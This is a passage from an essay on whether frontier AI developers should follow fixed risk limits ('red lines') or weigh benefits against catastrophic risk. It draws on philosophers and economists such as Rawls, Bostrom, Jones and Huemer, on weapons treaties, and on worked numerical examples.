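This case assumes that nobody should expose people to a grave risk without their agreement, and that benefits to others don't make up for doing so. Taken literally, these premises would rule out a great deal, including road traffic, since nobody has consented to every car that might hit them. People tolerate traffic because each risk is small, most of them also travel, and voters can change the rules. These conditions hold less well for frontier AI, particularly for people outside the few countries where companies build it.

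A red line doesn't obtain anyone's consent either. In the example, a model at the 1 in 10,000 limit would still impose 1,000 expected deaths a year on people who never agreed to the risk. The consent argument would also allow a parliament to decide, after a public debate, to accept the 3,000 deaths for the sake of the 5,000 lives, at least on behalf of its own citizens. It rules out a few executives making that choice for everyone, so it is mainly an argument for public authority over the decision.

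Those executives also have money at stake. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026. The day before, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety led the effort. According to its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people have signed. The statement doesn't call for red lines, and at least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, is not disinterested, because he co-founded xAI, a competitor.

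Still, the critics have identified a weakness in letting companies weigh benefits against harms. A developer that wants to release a model can underestimate the harm or exaggerate the benefit, and exaggerating the benefit is easier. Almost any frontier model might help cure a disease, and Anthropic may also count its own influence on safety research and policy as a benefit. Under a red line, only the risk estimate matters, so an inflated estimate of the benefit cannot justify a release.

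A developer can still get that number wrong, and under the Seoul commitments it also chooses the limit. Many supporters of red lines therefore want outsiders involved in both tasks. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. But the conflict of interest is a reason only against letting developers weigh the benefits. An independent regulator could weigh them instead, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug with dangerous side effects.

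### Limits that outsiders can check

Competitors are more likely to hold back if each can see that the others are doing the same. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used this idea to explain why armies didn't use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

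Benefit balancing, like a rule that allows "some gas" in war, makes violations hard to identify. If one company releases a dangerous model and says the benefits were large enough, its rivals can't easily tell an honest calculation from an excuse, and they may relax their own standards. With a clear prohibition, they would at least know whether a company had broken it.

The difficulty is making the prohibition clear. The essay *AI governance through global red lines* recommends starting with two boundaries, one around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that definitely isn't. Experts then study the cases in between until little doubt remains. Self-replication suits this method because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because an AI agent that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not count.

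The essay argues that once regulators have drawn the line, developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross it, just as a nuclear operator must show an extremely low chance of failure before starting a plant. It concedes that developers of current language models probably can't do this, and says they should then find another way to build AI. The position is consistent, but applied strictly, it could take most of today's frontier models off the market.

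Existing thresholds fall far short of this standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. The Berkeley threshold of "substantially more useful" is similarly vague. xAI's test-score limits are precise but don't measure risk. The case for bright lines is therefore stronger for specific acts, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, than for a limit on estimated residual risk like the one in the Seoul commitments. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model had crossed such a limit.

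### Promises made before the temptation

Even a company that wants to weigh benefits against risks may do better by promising not to. The reason is time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

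One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. If it could have bound itself to refuse, people wouldn't have built there.

Now suppose that an AI company's engineers could spend the months before a launch building safeguards. In invented units that include benefits and harms to everyone:

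- releasing the model with safeguards is worth 9;
- releasing it without them is worth 4;
- holding it back for a year is worth 3.

The engineers would rather work on new features, so they will build the safeguards only if they expect managers to hold back an unsafe model. If managers wait to decide until the model is ready, they will release it even without safeguards, because releasing it yields 4 and holding it back yields 3. The engineers know this and skip the safeguards, so the company gets 4. If managers have already committed to holding back an unsafe model, the engineers build the safeguards, and the company gets 9 without having to hold the model back.

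Nobody in this example is greedy or mistaken. In a real company, managers facing impatient investors might also convince themselves that the risk is lower. That is another reason to settle the rule early.

The promise works only if the engineers believe it. They have little reason to believe it if managers can rewrite the safety framework when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic did drop its broader commitment in February 2026. If the engineers do their best and the safeguards still fail, a binding promise also forces the company to accept 3 when it could have had 4. The loss would be far greater if the model could help end a pandemic. So a company should bind itself only if it expects the better preparation to outweigh these occasional losses, and that judgement itself requires weighing benefits against losses.

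### Rawls, Gardiner and Bostrom

Some philosophers' ideas seem to support red lines but in fact support lowering the total risk of catastrophe.

John Rawls made lexical priority well known in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He put basic liberties ahead of economic gains, so a government may not take away freedom of speech in exchange for higher incomes. It may still limit one liberty to protect liberty as a whole. The AI equivalent would be accepting one risk of catastrophe to reduce a larger one, but a limit on a developer's own model forbids that.

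But Rawls also warned that a principle should come first only if people can fully satisfy it, because otherwise the later principles never come into play. Minimising the chance of catastrophe fails this test because there is nearly always a little more risk to remove, whereas a developer can meet a fixed limit and then turn to curing diseases. Rawls's test therefore favours a fixed limit, although he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about companies.

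Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road. Gardiner, building on Rawls, therefore limits it to situations that meet four conditions:

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees;
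- the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept;
- those outcomes are realistic threats and not just imaginable ones.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI, because a person with an incurable disease cares a great deal about gains beyond what the world already has. It is easier to accept if the model is only somewhat better than existing ones, or if a safer route would lead to the same cures a few years later.

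Maximin also doesn't consider who causes the worst outcome. If a rival's model could cause the same catastrophe, the worst case is equally bad whether or not a company holds back its own model, so maximin gives the company no reason to stop. Governments that could together stop every developer could choose to remove the danger. Gardiner's principle therefore supports an international agreement more than it supports one company's promise.

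Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, set out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is explicitly about total risk. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would either cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

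Numbers like these leave ordinary benefits with almost no influence, but they still come from weighing outcomes. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that other goals matter too. Maxipok wouldn't support a permanent halt, because Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. It also doesn't directly cover a biological attack that killed millions but left humanity's long-term future intact.

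Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) comes closer to a limit on a developer's own acts. Nozick treats rights as "side constraints", so a person may not violate someone's rights even to prevent others from committing more violations. A developer that accepted this would be responsible for the risks it created and couldn't offset them by reducing risks elsewhere. Nozick recognised that risk is a problem for this view because almost everything people do has some chance of harming somebody. A risk limit above zero avoids that problem, but someone still has to justify setting it at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million.

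### The comparison with banned weapons

Governments have already agreed to absolute bans on some weapons, and supporters of AI red lines often cite these bans. The organisers of the Global Call point out that countries have destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines.

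These precedents show that rival states can agree on a prohibition, but not that they will give up something as useful as a frontier model. Civilians lose almost nothing when a government destroys its nerve gas, whereas AI models can combine a dangerous ability with a valuable one. Raman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a model for discovering medicines. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Banning the model would have meant losing a tool for finding drugs.

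The weapons treaties regulate dual-use materials by purpose. Armies used chlorine as a poison gas in the First World War, but factories may still use it to make plastics and treat water. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly allows laboratories to keep dangerous microbes in quantities that peaceful research justifies. Governments could treat AI the same way by banning its use to design weapons and requiring models to refuse such requests, while leaving the models on sale. The analogy fails if the refusals don't work, because a red line would then require the developer to withhold the whole model, and none of these three treaties requires a comparable sacrifice.

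The organisers' list also includes the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is a closer match. Refrigerators, aerosols and many other products relied on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments phased out most of these chemicals as manufacturers developed substitutes, but allowed temporary exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The chemicals' benefits therefore affected both the timetable and the exemptions.

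Biologists have taken another approach to valuable but dangerous research, using a threshold to trigger a review in which experts can take the research's value into account. The Fink Report (2004), from the US National Research Council, identified seven kinds of experiment that could help someone make a biological weapon, and recommended that experts review them before they went ahead. Jackson and colleagues consider the resulting framework the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern abilities that could enable mass harm.

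The landmine ban is the clearest test of whether an absolute promise can hold when abandoning it would bring a benefit, because mines are useful to armies. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, but the treaty lets them withdraw with six months' notice. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because they wanted to be able to use mines to defend themselves against Russia.

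## The case for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The five countries leaving the landmine treaty decided that they would be in more danger without mines than with them. Supporters of benefit balancing argue that companies and governments should make the same kind of comparison for AI, because a limit based only on risk ignores what people lose by staying under it.

### People accept options, not risks

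The classic version of this argument comes from *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff et al., 1981), a book on how societies decide whether a technology is safe enough. It argues that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and never accept a risk by itself. A patient may agree to an operation with a 2% chance of death if it is the only treatment for a fatal cancer, but refuse the same operation for a sore knee. If a safe drug for the cancer then appears, the patient should refuse the operation for that too, although it is no more dangerous than before. Whether a 2% risk is acceptable therefore depends on the benefit and the alternatives.

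Balancing can also be stricter than a limit, as with the nearly useless model in the earlier table. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, challenged the idea of a "de minimis" risk, one so small that regulators can ignore it. In Fischhoff's view, people shouldn't judge any risk apart from the benefits of the technology that creates it.

Fischhoff and colleagues found serious weaknesses in formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, in expert judgement, and in comparisons with risks that people already tolerate. They did not conclude that experts should simply add up costs and benefits. They showed what a decision-maker should compare, but left open how much weight each consequence deserves.

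### Cures that come too late

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a personal reason to count withheld benefits as losses. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and surviving an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If so, people will die of diseases it would have cured during every year of delay.

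Deaths that a withheld model would have prevented are easy to overlook. After an attack, investigators can count the victims and ask which model helped the attacker, but nobody will ever know which patients a withheld model would have saved. A company that expects blame only for the attack may therefore be more cautious than is good for people overall.

The argument assumes that failing to prevent a death is about as bad as causing one. Many people disagree, and almost everyone thinks that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. But governments approve vaccines with rare fatal side effects because they save far more people than they kill. Whether releasing a dangerous model is more like approving a vaccine or killing the healthy person depends partly on whether the people at risk also stand to gain.

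Although Amodei makes this argument, the essay's main proposal is to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, because an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since developers can change the odds. Amodei still considers a complete stop undesirable, partly because of the benefits. This position weighs benefits against risks, as does Anthropic's policy of explaining why its models' benefits justify their risks, and it favours a limited delay.

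### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to quantify the trade-off. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected well-being and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption (spending on goods and services) by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption for ever. Jones chose the 1% for illustration and describes such figures as "completely made up".

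The planner needs to compare extra consumption with lost lives. The values that Americans typically place on preventing a death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Let *g* be the growth that a year of AI brings, δ the chance of extinction in that year, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. The planner's rule is then:

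**Keep running the AI while δ × *v* ≤ *g*.**

At first δ × *v* is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner switches the AI on. If the yearly risk were 2%, δ × *v* would be 12% and the planner would never switch it on.

As people become richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more, so *v* rises. With a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Its curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

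Under log utility, where γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Someone gains as much by going from $2 million to $4 million a year as by going from $20,000 to $40,000. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the planner accepts a 33% chance of human extinction over that time (1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>).

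If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is 7 on a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life today is 6. In this case, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops at that point, after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

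The drop from 33% to 4% comes entirely from the view that extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have plenty. Most economists who study such questions use a γ of at least 1. Jones finds the results for log utility unappealing because a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

Even the cautious results are far more permissive than a red line. A 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

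### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction at the moment when people adopt the AI. The planner compares total well-being with and without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The highest risk that the planner would accept is:

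**δ\* = 1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with AI if humanity survives)**

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth because both bring people close to the same ceiling. Extra years of life have no such ceiling. Jones uses a net discount rate of 1% a year. Adding a 1% death rate makes the future worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of today's life. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so the planner would accept a 25% risk for the longer lives alone. This accounts for nearly all of the 27% in the bottom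 row.

The best argument for accepting a large risk is that AI could transform medicine. Faster economic growth is a much weaker reason, at least for people who are already well off. A developer that wants to justify a dangerous model by its benefits would need to show that the model will lengthen lives and that a safer model could not do the same.

Jones's planner also regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all these figures.

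### What to spend on reducing the risk

The same method can justify large sacrifices for safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the fact that the US government values a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of national income per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of national income to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of them.

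In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American per year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they are given the same total weight as today's population, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of national income.

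Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending, like the case for waiting, therefore depends on whether safety research works.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better guide for democracies than appeals to the vast number of future people, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. In their view, governments that spend so little now are failing to weigh benefits properly.

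### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's maxipok rule gives enormous weight to future lives, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what follows from a person-affecting view, on which only people alive today matter. It compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical revolution everyone now alive will eventually die too.

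The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

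This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also initially counts a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. Discounting future years at 3% annually lowers the 97% to about 44%.

People can also launch later, after more safety work. The table gives the best delay for people alive today in Bostrom's basic version, without discounting. Safety progress of 10% a year means the risk each year is 10% lower than the year before.

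| Risk if launched today | 1% safety progress a year | 10% safety progress a year | 50% safety progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting helps as long as it lowers the risk of a failed launch by more than it raises a person's chance of dying before a successful one. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's wait lowers it by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success, a loss of about 2 points. Because the gain and the loss are nearly equal, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of only eight months.

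The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short wait. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a steady rate of 1 in 40 a year. But most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lengthens the delay from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people's death rate rises as they age. So even on a person-affecting view, the case for a quick launch is weaker than the table suggests.

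Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. In most versions of the model that include this burst of progress, the best pause before full deployment lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom summarizes the advice to build quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal danger, Bostrom recommends that developers launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance.

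Even at the best launch time, the remaining risk can be enormous. One version of Bostrom's model includes discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and a declining value for each extra year of life. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the launch would have a 21% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom doesn't offer these results as policy advice, and warns that a real pause could backfire. For example, it might become permanent, or computing power might keep growing during it and make the eventual leap in capability more sudden.

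### When future generations count

People alive today would lose a great deal from a delay of a few decades, but the delay would barely shorten a future that could last millions of years. Extinction would end that future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who counted future people equally would accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

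The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) uses this to find the best time to launch, which is when another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by no more than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose, using an invented figure, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that superintelligence would remove them. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

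Jones's results seem to conflict on whether valuing the future more highly lowers the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and AI offering infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, valuing the future more highly raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. That increase depends heavily on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, under which fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, the acceptable risk is 50%. In both cases the planner must also choose between AI now and no AI ever. If a later, safer launch would give future generations the same long lives, valuing those generations more is a reason to wait.

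Several people have objected to leaving future generations out of the calculation. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now. By that reasoning, people with 40 years left would indeed accept a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. Another reader pointed out that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that a person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible ethics, and that people also want their parents to live longer. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and therefore has more to gain from a quick launch than most people, called this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" (Häggström,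 *Full speed ahead*).

### Benefits delayed or benefits lost

Supporters of red lines reply that a halt mostly postpones a model's benefits. If they are right, a company deciding whether to release now should count only what people would lose through the delay.

Jones accepts that it may be best to postpone AI while its risk can still be lowered, and to apply calculations like these only when it can be lowered no further. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause and economic growth without AI. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code, and in the new version pausing was the best choice in some cases.

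The earlier example shows how much the timing can matter. The model saved 5,000 lives a year, but its risks amounted to 3,000 expected deaths. Suppose that a year's work would cut the expected deaths to 500 without making the model less useful, and that a newer model will replace it in five years.

| Option | Expected net lives saved over five years |
|---|---|
| Release now and change nothing | 10,000 |
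| Wait a year, then release with better safeguards | 18,000 |
| Release now and add the safeguards after a year | 20,000 |

Waiting is much better than releasing the model and leaving it as it is. Releasing it now and fixing it later is better still, because the model already does more good than harm in its first year. Critics therefore need a reason why this wouldn't work. They have one if the company would publish the weights, if most of the danger comes at launch, as in Bostrom's calculations, or if a catastrophe in the first year would kill the people whom the model would have saved in later years. The argument for waiting is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers and poses a steady, limited risk.

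In the example, waiting a year still means that 5,000 people die whom the model would have saved. A company might prevent some of these deaths by giving hospitals and drug researchers early access, much as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity testers.

To be worthwhile, waiting also has to produce better safeguards. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If Amodei is right, a year of waiting would improve safety more now than it would have then. If safety research stalls, the benefits remain unavailable for as long as the company keeps waiting.

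None of this requires giving up balancing. The argument from delay refutes only the simple form, because the comparative form already counts waiting as an option, as Fischhoff's argument requires.

### When gains and risks fall on different people

A surgical patient takes the risk, gets the benefit and can refuse, whereas a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, with the old, the sick and the poor having the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy, well-off young people would do better to wait. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

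In Jones's first calculation, the risk a person would accept depends on how much they consume, so no single limit would suit everyone. With γ at 2, a person with the average American's consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8%.

These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows by the same 10%. If most of the gains go to shareholders and rich countries, a poor person takes the same risk for a much smaller gain. Cost-benefit analysts often set such problems aside on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but people killed in a catastrophe cannot be compensated.

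Supporters of balancing can respond by giving more weight to harms that fall on people who receive none of the benefits, or by requiring a company to share the gains before it imposes the risk. They would still need to decide who sets the weights. Fischhoff (1994) argues that nobody should judge a risk acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it.

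## Whether refusing all trade-offs is coherent

Some critics of absolute rules argue that nobody can refuse all trade-offs and still make sensible decisions under uncertainty. This objection doesn't depend on how many lives AI could save. A developer usually knows only that a model might cause a catastrophe, and a ban on causing catastrophes doesn't settle what to do when one is only possible.

Philosophers first met this problem with moral rules. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, however much good it would do. But no court is ever completely certain of a defendant's guilt, so someone who agrees with Anscombe still has to decide how much doubt is too much. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers:

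- zero tolerance, under which any chance of breaking the rule makes an act wrong;
- maximal tolerance, under which the rule applies only when someone is certain to break it;
- a risk threshold, above which the act is wrong whatever its benefits, and below which large enough benefits can justify it.

Maximal tolerance would permit every AI model, because nobody is certain that a model will cause a catastrophe. Huemer thinks the remaining options, zero tolerance and a threshold, both fail.

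### If any extra risk outweighs every benefit

A court that tolerated no risk of convicting an innocent person could never convict anyone. The nearest equivalent for AI is lexical priority, which ranks options by their chance of catastrophe and uses benefits only to break ties. Suppose one version of a model saves 5,000 lives a year and another saves 100, but the second has a chance of catastrophe that is lower by one in a trillion. A developer following lexical priority would have to choose the second. Two options almost never carry exactly the same chance of catastrophe, so benefits would almost never affect the decision.

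Huemer shows how far this can go with an example about charity. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who accepts this can either help many poor people or pay for an art school. The donor funds the school because it has some chance of producing a masterpiece. The donor then funds the next art school too, since almost anyone has a tiny chance of painting a masterpiece if paid to try, and the poor get nothing.

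A natural repair is to ignore very small chances, which Barrington (2022) calls "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed a version in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), and Martin Smith develops it further in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025). Smith imagines someone who believes that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. This person's friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. Strict lexical priority forbids the drive, but a rule that lets the driver ignore any chance below 1 in 5 million permits it.

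However, people can divide a risk into pieces that are each small enough to ignore. In another of Smith's examples, the friend takes a pill from a pile of 10 million, 10 of which are poisoned. The chance of taking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, and the friend may ignore all ten.

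An AI company could do the same by accident. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack per year is less than 1 in 3 million per day. Companies also assess dangers by category, so a model could in principle pass in each category while its combined risk was too high.

Smith's solution is to ignore only abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. Suppose a person who spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection has an 80% chance of infection. The chance in any one second averages about 1 in 4,500, but infection in that second would need no special explanation, so the person can't ignore it. By the same standard, a company couldn't ignore a way around its safeguards that its own testers had found, however few users were likely to find it.

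Measuring risk by abnormality stops people from dividing a risk into parts small enough to ignore, but it has odd results. If just one pill in the 10 million were poisoned, picking it would still be plain bad luck and need no special explanation. Someone who gave lexical priority to life would then have to withhold the pill, even though they could drive to the pharmacy at the same odds. A company choosing between two imperfect safeguards also needs to know how likely each is to fail, which a measure of abnormality doesn't provide.

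### Permitted separately, forbidden together

A threshold avoids these problems because it allows small risks without treating them as zero. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) identifies a different problem with thresholds.

Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. A person with a rifle believes it is right to kill someone who is deliberately causing an avalanche, but always wrong to kill someone who is doing so by accident. Each skier may be innocent, independently of the other.

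Suppose the rule forbids a shot if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then acceptable, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92<sup>2</sup>, or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. If the rule is applied to each shot separately to avoid this result, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would have to use two.

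Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle. If A is acceptable whether or not one does B, and B is acceptable whether or not one does A, then doing both should be acceptable. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as a bomb that is safe if someone cuts either of two wires alone but explodes if they cut both. The shots don't interfere in that way.

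The same thing happens with AI models. The safeguarded model in the earlier example had a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, which was under the limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the company releases ten such models, each with an independent risk and its own benefits.

| Models in use | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Limit on each model | Limit on the total |
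|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 | Permits | Permits |
| 2 | Just under 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | Permits | Permits |
| 3 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 12,000 | Permits | Forbids |
| 10 | 5 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | Permits | Forbids |

If the limit applies to each model separately, the company's total risk can reach five times the limit without breaking the rule. The same rule would forbid a single product that combined all ten models and had the same total risk. Companies decide how to package their models, so they can easily get around a rule that depends on packaging.

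Simple balancing avoids the problem as long as each model's benefits and harms don't depend on the other models. If each of the ten models does more good than harm, so do all ten together.

The figures in the table assume independent risks. If all ten models relied on the same filter and a single flaw would defeat it in every model, the chance of at least one catastrophe could stay near 0.5 in 10,000, although the catastrophe might be worse. The sum of the models' separate chances is therefore the highest the combined chance could be. The combined chance would also be lower if each new model replaced an old one.

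### When every option risks a catastrophe

A ban on risking catastrophe may also leave no permitted option. Suppose there is a 5 in 10,000 chance that a natural pandemic will kill 10 million people this year. A company's new model could help scientists develop a vaccine in time to cut that chance to 1 in 10,000, but releasing the model would add a 3 in 10,000 chance of an equally deadly attack. The total chance of catastrophe is 5 in 10,000 if the company withholds the model and about 4 in 10,000 if it releases it. A rule against choosing any option with a total chance above 1 in 10,000 would forbid both withholding and releasing the model.

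Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't make it coherent to refuse all trade-offs. Martin Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but one has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another has a 1% chance and the last has almost no chance. The doctor should choose the last drug. But if death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so all three drugs are equally bad and the doctor is allowed to use the most dangerous one.

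Lexical priority correctly favors choosing the safest drug in one case and releasing the model in the other, because it compares the probabilities. A limit on the company's own model, like the one in the Seoul commitments, doesn't create a deadlock either, because the company can always comply by withholding the model. But the larger risk of a pandemic then remains.

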